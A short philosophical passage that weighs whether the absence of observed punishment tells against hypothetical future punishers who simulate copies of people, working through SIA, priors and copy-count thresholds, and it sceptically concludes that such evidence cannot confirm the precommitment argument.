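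The absence of observed punishment does not rule out delayed punishment, whichever failure it is supposed to be for. But an ordinary life supports the idea only if one also accepts copies and a rule such as SIA. Even then, the chance of being a copy exceeds one half only if the prior for punishers is greater than one divided by the number of copies each person has. That threshold is about 11% with nine copies and one in a billion with a billion copies, provided no harmless simulators are also making copies. Failing to precommit would be what made suffering likely only if the punishers also spared people who had precommitted, and the absence of observed punishment cannot confirm that they would.
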